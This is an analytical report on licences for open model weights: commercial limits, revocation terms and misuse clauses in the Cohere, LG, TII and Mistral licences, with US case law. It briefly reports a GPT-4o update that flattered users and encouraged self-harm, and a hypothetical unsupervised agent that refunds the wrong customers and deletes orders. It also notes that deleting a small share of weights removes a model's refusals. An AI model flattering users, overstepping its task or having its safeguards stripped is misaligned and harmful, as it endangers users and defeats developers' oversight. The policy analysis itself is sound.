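# Non-commercial and custom licences as controls on open model weights

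## Open model weights, their licences and how to judge a licence as a control

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind a chatbot, consists almost entirely of numbers called weights. Large models have billions of them. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over a huge body of text until the model predicts that text well. The weights then determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Running the model also requires a separate program, the inference software, which loads the weights and does the arithmetic. Henderson and Lemley (2025) point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite this program easily. In practice, then, anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

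Some developers keep a model's weights private, while others release open-weight models, which the public can download and run on its own machines. The release normally carries a licence that sets out who may use the model and on what terms. Some licences allow nearly any use. Others exclude businesses or companies above a certain size, or prohibit a list of harmful uses. Developers have offered such lists to governments as a safety measure. When a US agency asked in 2024 whether open models could do harm in areas like health care and criminal justice, Meta pointed in its reply to the policy attached to its Llama 2 model, which prohibits certain high-risk uses. How far governments can rely on a licence depends a good deal on what people can do with the weights once they have downloaded them.

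### What a download gives its holder

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes seven levels of access to a model. At the most closed level, nobody outside the company can use the model. Next come chat applications, then programming interfaces (APIs), through which other software sends requests to the model, and then APIs that also let customers adjust it. At all these levels, the model stays on machines that the developer controls. The remaining levels begin with published weights and end with weights, training data and code that anyone may use without restriction. Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight, because the developer has published neither the training data nor the training code.

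Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model offline, on private data that stays on their own machines. They can fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on examples they choose, for instance to improve its grasp of a minority language or to teach it to take medical notes. They can merge it with other models, or quantize it, which means storing the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. They can also build it into an agent that operates other software, and pass the result on to others. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) stresses that none of this needs the developer's cooperation or knowledge.

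The holder of a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the effects of that training are stored in the weights, which the holder can change. Henderson and Lemley cite an experiment in which deleting about three per cent of a model's weights was enough to remove its refusals. A developer can also ship a separate filter that screens inputs and outputs, but the user can leave it switched off. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that the largest open models need substantial computing power and skill to run and fine-tune, so misuse of them is likely to come from well-resourced groups. This constraint does not apply to smaller models.

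### Why the developer cannot see or switch off a copy

A company that runs a model on its own servers sees every request and can refuse further ones. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned from its hosted Claude models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, only some of its bans in that period. Anthropic could tell that 560 of the accounts had been used to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. OpenAI used the same power to ban a developer who had built a talking imitation of the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips.

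Hosting a model does not guarantee that users comply with its terms, though. A company can ban a user only if someone notices a violation, and Henderson and Lemley think it is unclear how closely companies monitor their users. Close monitoring also means reading material that may be confidential, and a banned user may open another account. Still, the company can ban users without going to court.

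A developer cannot withdraw a copy of a model's weights once someone has downloaded it. The weights are a file, and people can run them on a private machine without an account with the developer or any record being sent to it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year and which was drawing over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

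Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, can take a page down, which stops many casual users. This does not remove copies that people have already downloaded or uploaded elsewhere. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can withdraw them after release. Similarly, an improved version helps only those who choose to install it.

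So, according to Henderson and Lemley, the developer of an open-weight model is left with looking for misuse and taking legal action. The licence would be the basis for that legal action.

### Licence and contract

The word "licence" covers two legal ideas, copyright permission and contract, which often appear in one document. Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute a work, and a copyright licence permits what copyright would otherwise forbid. Someone who copies the work outside the limits of that permission infringes the copyright, whether or not they agreed to the licence. A contract binds only the people who accepted it, and if one of them breaks a promise in it, the other side can sue.

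*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) shows why it matters whether a licence's requirements are conditions or promises. Robert Jacobsen managed a volunteer project that wrote software for programming the chips in model locomotives and released it under an open-source licence. A commercial rival run by Matthew Katzer put parts of the files into its own product and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the record of changes that the licence required. The trial court treated those requirements as promises, so Jacobsen had at most a contract claim, and it refused to order Katzer to stop. The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, set that ruling aside. It read the requirements as conditions on the permission itself, so anyone who ignored them had no permission and was infringing copyright. Under the rules the court was applying, this made a quick injunction easier to get, because courts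 presumed the necessary irreparable harm for a copyright owner with a strong case but not for a party suing over a broken contract.

Both sides agreed that Jacobsen owned the copyright, but Henderson and Lemley argue that model weights are probably not copyrightable at all. If they are right, a developer can rely only on the contract, so it matters whether the user accepted its terms. Some developers gate their downloads, requiring users to log in and agree to the terms first. But a person who gets the model from a colleague or a re-upload may never see those terms. Henderson and Lemley report that researchers regularly re-upload models under different licences.

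### Three kinds of restriction

Restrictive licences for open weights rely mainly on three devices.

A non-commercial term forbids use for business or profit, though licences define such use differently. A revenue threshold excludes companies that earn more than a stated sum from the licence and lets everyone else use the model commercially. A misuse clause bars all users from harmful uses such as fraud, harassment or impersonation. Developers often list the forbidden uses in a separate acceptable use policy, which the licence incorporates.

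Three hypothetical users show how little non-commercial terms, revenue thresholds and misuse clauses overlap. A bank that uses the model to answer customers' questions breaks a non-commercial term and probably exceeds a revenue threshold, but harms nobody. A teenager who uses it to harass a classmate earns nothing and breaks only a misuse clause. A small gang that uses it for fraud is making money, so it breaks both the non-commercial term and the misuse clause, but its revenue may be below any threshold. Non-commercial terms and revenue thresholds are mostly ways to charge users who can pay. When they limit harm, they do so by reducing the number of users or by catching wrongdoers who happen to be making money.

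None of the three is compatible with open source in the established sense. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) forbids licences from discriminating against any person or group, which rules out revenue thresholds. It also forbids them from restricting any field of activity (business is its example), which rules out non-commercial terms and misuse clauses.

Licence limits that are incompatible with open source need not be equally objectionable. In *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023), the think tank Open Future argued for judging limits on behaviour separately from limits that hold back competitors. It saw limits on behaviour as an attempt to balance sharing against risk, which some open-source advocates accept and others reject, and limits on competitors as more controversial. The distinction also helps in judging licences as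 controls, since a clause can succeed in protecting revenue and do nothing about misuse.

### Five tests

Five questions, taken in order, cover most of what someone would need to know before relying on a licence to prevent a harm.

1. Does the text forbid the harm? A non-commercial term leaves the teenager alone. A text can also forbid too much to be taken at its word. Henderson and Lemley found that companies ban the use of their models for professional advice without expert supervision, while the models themselves answer medical, legal and financial questions readily.
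2. Does it bind the person who does the harm? This depends on whether copyright protects the weights and, if it does not, on whether that person accepted a contract.
3. Can anyone see a breach? The bank's chatbot is public, and a curious customer might work out which model it runs on. A fraudulent email written on a private computer can look just like an honest one, and nothing in it need point back to a particular model.
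4. Does anyone act on the breach? Somebody needs the legal right to sue, the money, and a reason to bother. Henderson and Lemley, writing in 2025, knew of no developer that had gone to court over its rules on responsible use.
5. Does behaviour change? People may stay away from a forbidden use, or they may carry on regardless, or move to another model whose licence permits it.

The first four questions follow the steps by which a legal threat would reach a wrongdoer. The last is partly independent of them. A company with cautious lawyers may avoid a model because of a clause that no court would enforce and that nobody would catch it breaking, so the licence changes its behaviour without any legal force. Conversely, a developer might win its case against one user while many others, who never heard of the case, go on as before.

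Meta's licence terms prohibit military use of its open-weight models, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites an allegation that someone put the models to military use anyway. The paper concludes that legal protections offer little practical security once weights are public. If the allegation is true, the prohibition failed to stop at least one user, though the breach did come to light. The example doesn't show how many military contractors read the same terms and chose something else, because those cases would be invisible. Measuring the clause's effect on behaviour would require some comparison between models with the clause and models without it.

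### The four developers

Four developers outside the United States and China have published weights under their own restrictive licences. Cohere is a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, and under its agreement with the German firm Aleph Alpha it has headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. LG AI Research is the AI laboratory of the South Korean LG group and publishes the EXAONE models. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is a research institute in the United Arab Emirates whose Falcon models are among the few strong ones built with public money. Mistral AI is a French company that has released open weights and sold access to its models from the start.

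Location is much of the reason to study them. Most frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models, are American or Chinese. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* tabulates the safety frameworks of twelve companies, nine of them American; Cohere is one of the other three. The report also identifies Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, as particularly important suppliers of open weights. Rules aimed at American and Chinese developers may not apply to a laboratory in Seoul or Abu Dhabi, even though anyone in the United States or China can download its weights. The licence may then be the only restriction attached to those weights. It also raises legal questions that the existing analysis only partly answers, because Henderson and Lemley write about US law and a court elsewhere could treat copyright and contract differently.

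The practice is also becoming less common. By late 2026 Cohere, LG and Mistral had released flagship models under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows any use, including commercial use, with only minor duties such as keeping notices. Their older models remain available under the restrictive licences.

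## Commercial limits in the Cohere, LG, TII and Mistral licences

The commercial terms in these licences differ more than their labels suggest. One Mistral licence lets a company test a model but not use it in production, another prohibits tests aimed at future sales, and a third allows nearly all uses until the company's revenue exceeds a limit. Cohere and LG both label their licences "NC", for non-commercial, but Cohere cannot revoke its licence from a user who complies with the terms, while LG reserves the right to cancel or change its licence at any time.

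### Cohere: a standard licence for creative work

Cohere released Command R and Command A, its main open-weight language models, under CC BY-NC 4.0. Creative Commons wrote this licence for works such as photographs and textbooks. "BY" means that users must credit the creator. Cohere kept the standard text and added one paragraph that makes permission also depend on following its acceptable use policy.

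Command A's licence defines non-commercial as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". This depends on the purpose of the use, so a company can be a non-commercial user and a charity can be a commercial one. A bank's engineer who studies Command A's errors for an academic paper is probably within the licence. If the same engineer compares it with rival models to choose one for the bank's chatbot, that use probably falls outside the licence because its aim is commercial. The licence gives no examples that would settle such cases.

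The standard licence text for Command R lets non-commercial users copy, share and modify the model. It covers the licensed material and "adapted material", meaning works derived from it in a way that needs copyright permission, but doesn't mention the model's outputs. An output is hard to describe as an adaptation of the weights, so the text probably doesn't restrict what people do with outputs once they have them. Running the model to sell its outputs would still be commercial use.

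### Paid contractors: Great Minds v. FedEx Office

US courts have already applied this definition of non-commercial use. Great Minds, a non-profit, sells its Eureka Math curriculum as books and also gives it away under a Creative Commons licence with the same definition as Cohere's. School districts paid FedEx Office shops to copy the free materials. In late 2015 and early 2016, Great Minds found shops in Michigan and New York doing this and demanded that FedEx pay royalties or stop. FedEx refused, and Great Minds sued for copyright infringement.

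The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, decided *Great Minds v. FedEx Office & Print Services, Inc.* in 2018. FedEx conceded that its copying was commercial and that the licence would not have allowed it if FedEx had been the licensee. Great Minds did not argue that the school districts had any commercial purpose. The court held that a non-commercial licensee may pay a business to do its copying unless the licence clearly provides otherwise, and this licence had no clause on the point. FedEx had acted as the districts' agent and needed no licence of its own.

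Great Minds had relied on a clause that automatically offers the licence to every recipient of the material. It argued that FedEx, having received the files, was a licensee bound by the non-commercial limit. The judges replied that this reasoning would make every teacher who handled the worksheets a separate licensee. They saw no reason to distinguish a school that copies on its own machines from one that pays a shop to do it. However, they noted that FedEx had sold a copying service rather than ready-made copies of the curriculum, and they agreed with the trial judge that a licensee who sold copies would exceed the licence.

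The two courts reached the same result for different reasons. The trial judge had pointed to the licensee's right to share the work "by any means or process", according to Creative Commons (2018). The Second Circuit thought this phrase had no bearing on hiring help, and relied on general agency law. This makes the Second Circuit's ruling more useful for model licences, because agency law would apply to any licence that doesn't mention contractors. Great Minds brought a similar suit against Office Depot, and Techdirt's *Creative Commons Continues To Try To Help Courts Understand What Its NonCommercial* (2018) reproduces part of the brief in which Creative Commons asked that court to follow the Second Circuit. Office Depot won on appeal in 2019.

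A university laboratory without its own hardware could rely on the same reasoning to pay a cloud company to run Command R, or a consultant to fine-tune it, even though the contractor makes a profit. A company that sold ready-made access to Command R to the public would have a weaker case because it would look more like a seller of copies. Under the ruling, licensors can still write a stricter rule, as Mistral does in its Research License.

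### LG: research only, then research and teaching

LG Management Development Institute, an LG company, licenses the EXAONE models. Its *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.1* covers EXAONE Deep, and version 1.2 covers that model's successor, EXAONE 4.0. Both versions allow research, including testing and evaluation, but forbid any commercial purpose. Their main example of a commercial purpose is a product that brings in revenue "directly or indirectly".

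Version 1.1 of LG's EXAONE licence allows only research, so it does not let a lecturer set a class exercise with EXAONE Deep unless the exercise counts as research. Version 1.2 also allows education, and lists learning, teaching and training.

The larger change in version 1.2 of LG's licence is that LG gives up any claim to outputs, though it still forbids their commercial use. Under version 1.1, LG owned everything the model generated, even after the user had edited it, and allowed its use only for research. Under version 1.2, a student who asks EXAONE 4.0 for a slogan can keep it, but would break the licence by selling T-shirts printed with it.

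LG also relaxed its rule on building other models. Version 1.1 forbids using the model, its derivatives or its outputs to develop or improve "other models". Read literally, this stops a researcher from training a second model on EXAONE Deep's answers, a common technique called distillation, even for a paper. Version 1.2 forbids this only for models that compete with LG's, but doesn't define "compete". EXAONE 4.0 comes in a large and a small size and handles Korean, English and Spanish, so many models might count as competitors. A copy of LG's model card, the page that describes a model for downloaders, is on Hugging Face at *GMODEOS/EXAONE-4.0-1.2B*. It lists the changes on education, outputs and competing models as the main differences from the older licence, and advertises a version hosted on FriendliAI that is licensed for commercial use.

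LG did not relax its terms on derivatives. Users may fine-tune the model for the permitted purposes, but they must put "EXAONE" at the beginning of the new model's name, and LG owns the result under both versions of the licence. If a laboratory adapts EXAONE 4.0 to medical Korean, LG owns the adapted model, though as far as LG is concerned the laboratory owns the model's output. The naming rule makes derivatives easy to recognise when their makers follow it.

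Two clauses of LG's licence are in tension over whether licensees may pass the model on. Clause 2.1(d) lets them "distribute the Model and Derivatives in each case with a copy of this Agreement", but clause 2.2 prohibits any use beyond the scope of the licence, "including any commercial application or external distribution", without LG's written consent.

There are at least two ways to reconcile clauses 2.1(d) and 2.2. Clause 2.2 may apply only to distribution that clause 2.1(d) doesn't cover, such as sharing the weights without the licence text. Or clause 2.1(d) may cover only sharing inside an organisation, so that any outside sharing needs consent. The first reading seems better, because a copy of the agreement would matter most to an outsider who had never seen it, but a cautious university lawyer could reasonably insist on the second. The GMODEOS page offers EXAONE 4.0 from an account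 that isn't LG's, and whether it complies could depend on which reading is right.

### TII: from a share of revenue to free use

TII (2023) started with a royalty on commercial use. Its May 2023 licence covers six early Falcon models, the largest of which are Falcon-40B and Falcon-40B-Instruct. It defines commercial use as a use that brings in revenue directly, or a new use that can reasonably be expected to. Anyone who wants to use the models commercially must first apply to TII by email. The royalty is 10 per cent unless TII's written permission states another rate.

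The royalty applies only to revenue from the use of Falcon, and only to the part above $1 million a year. A company that earned $3 million from a Falcon product in a year would pay 10 per cent of $2 million, or $200,000. Staff could use Falcon for internal work free of charge if no revenue came directly from that use.

Two less obvious terms made the licence stricter. It counted any model trained on Falcon's outputs as a derivative, so a company that distilled Falcon-40B into a smaller model would owe royalties on that model too. It also required non-commercial users who distributed a derivative to apply the same licence and provide the "source", including their fine-tuning datasets. Commercial users could distribute their derivatives on other terms, and so could keep their training data private. TII soon moved Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B to Apache 2.0, so the royalty terms now matter mainly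 as an example of licence design.

When TII released Falcon 180B in September 2023, it dropped the royalty for ordinary commercial use but restricted hosting. The licence (TII, 2024) does not permit "Hosting Use", which means offering the model to outside users through an API, either as a shared copy or as a managed service. A company that wants to do this must apply for a separate licence. Products that run Falcon 180B in the background do not count as hosting.

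TII's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains the distinction in plainer terms. Companies may build and sell applications on Falcon 180B and use it in their internal tools. A cloud provider may rent out machines on which a customer runs its own dedicated copy, but it may not sell access to a copy that many customers share. This resembles the distinction in the FedEx case between helping a licensee and selling the work to anyone, though TII put its rule in writing.

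The hosting rule limits competitors, which Open Future considered more controversial than limiting behaviour. It is easier to police than most commercial terms, since a business that sells API access to Falcon 180B has to advertise it. Anyone who redistributes the model must pass on the hosting restrictions "as set out in Section 8", but section 8 concerns trademarks and the hosting rule is in section 9. A court would probably read the reference as a drafting mistake.

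TII's later licences drop the hosting rule as well. Falcon 2 11B (May 2024) and Falcon Mamba 7B (August 2024) each have their own licence. Falcon 3 and Falcon-H1 use a general licence from December 2024, which TII can attach to any model. All three licences allow commercial use without a royalty, but users must follow an acceptable use policy and credit TII in public statements about any derivative.

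TII sets stricter terms for the model it hosts itself. Its terms for the Falcon mobile app, in effect since November 2025, forbid users from exploiting the app commercially or using it to build competing services, and they give TII the rights to the app's outputs. None of the later weight licences contains such terms. Users can avoid them by downloading the weights of a Falcon model and running it without the app.

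### Mistral: three licences with three different limits

Mistral AI (2024) introduced its Non-Production License on 29 May 2024 with Codestral, a model for writing code. The company complained that partners built high-margin products on its models without always contributing to its success, and it created the licence in response.

The developer Simon Willison quotes the central clause of Codestral's licence in *30th May 2024* (Willison, 2024). It lets users run the models "for testing, research, Personal, or evaluation purposes in Non-Production Environments". Users may not supply the models to others in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A company may therefore test Codestral but not use it in its live business.

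BigDATAwire's *Mistral AI Unveils Codestral, Its First GenAI Model For Developers* (2024) quotes a further restriction on "any internal usage by employees in the context of the company's business activities". Together with the permission to test, this restriction suggests that a software company's engineers could test Codestral on sample problems but could not use it to write the company's own software.

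The clause that Willison quotes mentions models and derivatives but not outputs. ETCentric, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, described the ban on commercial use as covering outputs too. If it does, a company could not include in its product even a function that Codestral wrote during a permitted test. Willison noted that companies could use Codestral commercially through Mistral's paid API. Mistral AI's *Codestral* (2024), the documentation page for the first version, lists 16 June 2025 as the model's retirement date and refers users to a newer Codestral.

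The Research License, which Mistral used for Mistral Large 2 and Pixtral Large, is stricter. It permits only "Research Purposes", defined as personal, scientific or academic research that is non-commercial and has no direct or indirect connection to business operations. Employees and contractors of companies may not use the model for their daily tasks or for any activity meant to generate revenue, including testing and proofs of concept. Commercial entities may not distribute the model, even for free, and hosting counts as distribution. The limits also apply to outputs, although Mistral claims no ownership of them.

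The Second Circuit found no express wording of this kind in the Great Minds licence. If a university laboratory hired a consulting firm to fine-tune Mistral Large 2, the consultants would be using the model in their daily tasks for a company, which the definition excludes even if the laboratory's own purpose is pure research. Cohere's licence has no such wording, so the laboratory could argue that the consultants were only its agents.

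With Devstral 2, a coding model released in December 2025, Mistral switched from limits on the type of use to a limit based on company revenue. Its *Modified MIT License* (2025) keeps the permissive MIT licence's rights to use, modify and sell the model, but withdraws them all from anyone whose company had global consolidated revenue above $20 million in the preceding month, or about $240 million a year. Consolidated revenue covers the whole corporate group, so a large group can't avoid the limit by downloading the model through a small subsidiary. The restriction also applies to derivatives, including those made by others.

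ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes Mistral's description of Mistral Medium 3.5, a 2026 model whose weights also carry a licence called Modified MIT. The name does not show what Mistral modified, so a company should check the threshold for each model.

### Withdrawing or changing the permission

Cohere's grant is irrevocable. Cohere may stop offering a model or offer it on new terms, but people who already hold the licence keep it. A user who breaks the terms loses the rights automatically, and regains them by fixing the breach within 30 days of discovering it. A start-up that discovered Command R in one of its paid products could regain its licence by removing the model within 30 days, though Cohere could still seek a remedy for the breach. After the 30 days, only Cohere can restore the rights.

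TII's grants are perpetual and irrevocable, and none of its licences has a clause that ends the copyright permission for a breach, though they do end the patent permission of anyone who files a patent suit over the model. However, every licence since Falcon 180B requires users to follow the latest version of TII's acceptable use policy and to watch the policy's web address for updates. TII can therefore forbid more uses even though it cannot revoke the licence. Cohere's addendum also refers to a policy at a web address, but has no rule on whether later versions bind existing users.

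Of the four companies, LG keeps the most power. It may end the agreement at any time, "with or without cause". The user must then destroy every copy of the model and its derivatives, including backups, and confirm this in writing. Version 1.1 extends this requirement to outputs, so a laboratory that had based a paper on data generated with EXAONE Deep would have to delete that data. LG may also change the terms by posting a new text on its website. Users are responsible for checking for changes, and continued use of the model counts as acceptance.

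LG's licence lets the company withdraw the model from everyone at once, which on paper makes it the best suited of the four to a sudden safety problem. But withdrawal depends on thousands of people deleting files that LG cannot see, and the people most likely to comply are also the least likely to be misusing the model. The clause also burdens careful users, who may hesitate to build a three-year research project on a permission that can end without a reason.

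Mistral's Research License falls between Cohere's and LG's. Mistral may terminate it only for a breach, after which the user must delete all copies, and no clause lets Mistral change the text on its own. The licence also ends immediately if the user files a lawsuit alleging that the model infringes their rights. For example, a novelist who downloaded Mistral Large 2 to check whether it reproduced her books would lose her licence if she sued for infringement.

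The Modified MIT text contains no termination clause, but its revenue test uses the preceding month, so a company can lose its rights and later regain them. A toy retailer that normally earns $15 million a month and earns $30 million in December would have no rights in January and would regain them in February. The text has no rule for products already running on the model in January.

### One firm and one laboratory under every licence

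The table compares a firm with $25 million in monthly revenue and a university laboratory, assuming that both follow the acceptable use policies. The firm wants to test a model for a possible product, let its staff use it in their own work, host it for clients through an API, and sell a fine-tuned version. The laboratory wants to run experiments on the model and publish the results.

| Licence | Firm tests | Firm uses internally | Firm hosts for clients | Firm sells fine-tuned version | University laboratory |
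|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, CC BY-NC 4.0 | Doubtful | Probably not | No | No | Yes |
| LG, EXAONE 1.1-NC and 1.2-NC | Doubtful | No | No | No | Yes |
| TII, Falcon licence of May 2023 | Free, unless the firm expects revenue from the use | Free, if no revenue comes directly from it | With permission and royalty | With permission and royalty | Yes |
| TII, Falcon 180B | Yes | Yes | Shared API only with a separate licence | Yes | Yes |
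| TII, Falcon 2, Falcon 3 and Falcon-H1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral, Non-Production | Yes, outside production | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral, Research | No | No | No | No | Yes, without business links |
| Mistral, Modified MIT | No | No | No | No | Depends on the university's revenue |

The two entries are marked "doubtful" for different reasons. Cohere's definition depends on whether the firm's test is mainly directed at commercial advantage, and a test for a possible product probably is. LG's licence lists testing and evaluation among the permitted forms of research, but bans use for developing products that earn revenue. The firm might be safe while it only measures how well EXAONE 4.0 answers questions, but it would be in breach once it began building the product.

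Mistral's Modified MIT licence is stricter for this firm than the Non-Production License. The firm may not even run a trial of Devstral 2, while a rival with $19 million in monthly revenue could host it and sell a fine-tuned version without paying anything. The firm can ask Mistral for a commercial licence, which Mistral may refuse, or use the model on Mistral's own servers. It can also choose the smaller Devstral Small 2, which Mistral released under Apache 2.0 and VentureBeat suggested for large companies that want to build internal tools or run a model on their own machines.

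Most of the licences clearly allow university laboratories to use the models. Mistral's Research License is a problem if a company such as a car manufacturer funds the project, because the research would then be at least indirectly connected to commercial activity. It may also exclude ordinary teaching, since its definition covers only research. LG's version 1.2 licence is better suited to teaching.

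The Modified MIT licence for Devstral 2 applies its revenue limit of $20 million a month to "your company (or that of your employer)", and many large universities take in more than that. Read literally, the licence gives their researchers no rights in the model, even for work that the much stricter Research License would allow. Mistral may not have intended this, and a court might not count a university's income as revenue in the relevant sense. But the same wording fairly clearly excludes a software engineer who wants to try Devstral 2 at home on a hobby project, if she works for a large bank whose revenue exceeds the limit.

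## What the four developers' licences say about harmful use

Commercial terms exclude some users and leave the rest free to do almost anything, whereas misuse clauses apply to every user, whatever they earn. Cohere, LG and TII attach misuse clauses to their weights, though the level of detail varies widely. Mistral includes none in its Research License or its Modified MIT licence, although it forbids many harmful uses of the models when they run on its own servers.

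### Where misuse clauses come from

The idea of adding limits on harmful use to AI licences, known as Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), dates from 2018. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argued that developers should set legally enforceable limits, based on their own view of how people should use their systems, to complement legislation.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, add that laws take a long time to pass and cannot easily address the weaknesses of a single model. A translation system that makes many mistakes may be fine for recreation but dangerous for medical documents, and its developer can prohibit the medical use in the licence. Some of them helped design the RAIL licences, so they are advocates as well as researchers.

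BigScience, an international research collaboration, released BLOOM, a large multilingual language model, in 2022. BLOOM's licence lets people adapt and share the model but forbids using it to break the law, spread verifiably false information or predict whether someone will commit a crime, among other things. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a similar licence.

McDuff and colleagues found 41,700 model repositories under RAIL licences on Hugging Face in January 2024, up from 209 in September 2022. These made up 24.0 per cent of the 174,163 repositories that stated a licence. RAIL ranked second to Apache by number of repositories and fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons. Image generation was the most common use of the RAIL models, and many of their makers had probably started from Stable Diffusion and kept its licence, so the count overstates how many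 developers chose the clauses for themselves.

A newer count does not show that the growth continued. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,875 heavily downloaded models, which account for about half of all downloads from Hugging Face. Models with an acceptable use policy received 14.5 per cent of downloads in 2023 and 9.7 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. The paper's discussion describes licences with use conditions as increasing, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. In 2025, models with no documented licence received 31.2 per cent of downloads, more than three times the share of models with an acceptable use policy.

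### What Cohere, LG and TII forbid

The policy on Cohere's open weights comes from its research arm, Cohere Labs. It requires users to obey the law and lists six forbidden uses, five of which concern harm to people: violence and hate speech, harassment, sexual exploitation, misuse of sensitive personal information, and fraud. The fraud entry is the most detailed, with examples such as spam, catfishing, phishing, false reviews and deepfakes.

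The remaining entry in Cohere's list forbids generating synthetic data for commercial purposes, for instance to train or benchmark a product. The standard Creative Commons text doesn't mention outputs, so this entry adds a restriction. A company that had Command R write 50,000 customer questions and trained its own chatbot on them would break the policy, even if nobody was harmed.

LG Management Development Institute's licence for EXAONE 4.0 has separate clauses on "Unlawful Use" and "Ethical Use". The first forbids illegal, fraudulent or unauthorised activities, including the creation of "malicious, deceptive, or unlawful content". The second forbids false or misleading information, discriminatory or offensive content, and infringement of other people's rights. It also forbids any use that causes harm, "whether physical, mental, emotional, or financial", to individuals, organisations or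 communities. Users must take all reasonable measures to prevent misuse that could lead to harm.

TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* is only four lines long. Users may not:

1. break any applicable law;
2. exploit or harm "minors and/or living beings", or try to;
3. generate or spread verifiably false information in order to harm others;
4. defame, disparage or otherwise harass others.

These lines closely resemble clauses in the earlier RAIL licences. TII's ban on harming minors has a close counterpart there, but its extension to all living beings does not. McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 types, and found that Falcon's licence had a smaller set than the others. They also interviewed four developers who had used responsible AI licences, one of whom said that licensing was "not our expertise". This may help explain why developers copy one another's clauses.

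### Mistral's usage policy stops at its own servers

Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) prohibits phishing, financial scams, impersonation, weapons development and much else, but it applies only to products on Mistral's own platform. It expressly excludes products on a customer's or partner's infrastructure, as well as "our open-source AI models and products".

The exclusion applies to models under the Research License even if they are not really open source, because the policy covers only what users access through Mistral's platform, and neither the Research License nor the Modified MIT licence refers to it. *Scope Exclusion for Non-Platform Deployments*, from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, records that the exclusion was still there in July 2026, after Mistral had updated the policy in May. ConductAtlas lists no equivalent among the 352 platforms it compares, though many of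 those may have no downloadable models to exclude.

The exclusion makes some sense given the penalties. Under the policy, Mistral AI can suspend or close an account and report the user to the authorities, but closing an account doesn't stop someone who already has the weights from using them. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) require customers who use its servers to follow the policy.

Yet Mistral's terms for customers who run its products on their own infrastructure require users of audio products, including voice-cloning products, to follow the Usage Policy. Mistral evidently thought a written promise was worth having there, even without control of the servers. It does not ask people who download Devstral 2 or Mistral Large 2 for the same promise.

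Mistral AI's model card, *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, comes closest to a rule against harmful use. Below the name of the licence, it tells users not to violate "any third party's rights, including intellectual property rights". This could cover some harassment or invasion of privacy as well as copyright infringement. But the sentence is on the model card, so it's unclear whether it binds anyone who received the weights under the licence alone.

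### Four harmful uses

Four cases show how much the licences cover. In the phishing case, a gang uses a model to write thousands of emails that appear to come from a bank. In the network case, an intruder uses it to write malware that locks a hospital's files. In the weapon case, someone asks it how to grow and spread a dangerous pathogen. In the agent case, a shop owner connects the model to the shop's email and payment accounts and leaves it running unchecked for a month. The agent refunds the wrong customers and deletes their orders.

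| Licence | Phishing | Network attack | Biological weapon | Unsupervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, CC BY-NC 4.0 with policy | Forbidden by name | Only the duty to obey the law | Duty to obey the law; perhaps the ban on violence | No clause on supervision |
| LG, EXAONE 1.2-NC | Bans on fraud and deceptive content | Bans on unauthorised activities and malicious content | Ban on illegal use; ban on harm once harm occurs | Ban on harm once harm occurs |
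| TII, Falcon 180B and later | Ban on illegal use; probably the ban on false information | Only the ban on illegal use | Ban on harming living beings; ban on illegal use | No clause on supervision |
| Mistral, Research | Only the limit to research | Only the limit to research | Perhaps nothing | Only the limit to research |
| Mistral, Modified MIT | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Cohere's policy covers phishing most clearly, and LG's and TII's texts can fairly easily be read to cover it too. A gang that used a model for phishing would breach the Modified MIT licence only if its revenue exceeded $20 million a month.

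Neither Cohere's licence nor TII's mentions hacking or malware, so both rely on the general duty to obey the law. Cohere's ban on collecting personal information without authority would also apply if a hacker stole patient records. BigScience's licence had the same gap, but the related CodeML OpenRAIL licence, written for models that generate code, forbids making malware. Breaking into a hospital's network is already a crime almost everywhere, so a general ban on illegal use adds at most a claim by the developer against the intruder, if the clause is valid. Whether the ban applies is also uncertain when the attacker is a government agency whose own country permits the operation, because the parties could dispute which law is "applicable".

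In the biological weapon case, the licences differ in how early their bans apply. LG forbids use "in a way that causes harm", which, read literally, means there is no breach until somebody falls ill. The ban on illegal use may apply sooner, depending on when preparation becomes a crime. TII forbids use "for the purpose of" harming living beings or attempting to, so it covers someone who is still reading about pathogens with an attack in mind. TII's wording, though odd, therefore covers this case best of the four developers' texts.

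Mistral's Research License is weakest on harmful use, because its definition of research could cover an amateur who studies a pathogen alone and for no profit, whatever the purpose. Mistral AI forbids content related to weapons development on its own platform, so asking for help there to turn a pathogen into a weapon would break its rules.

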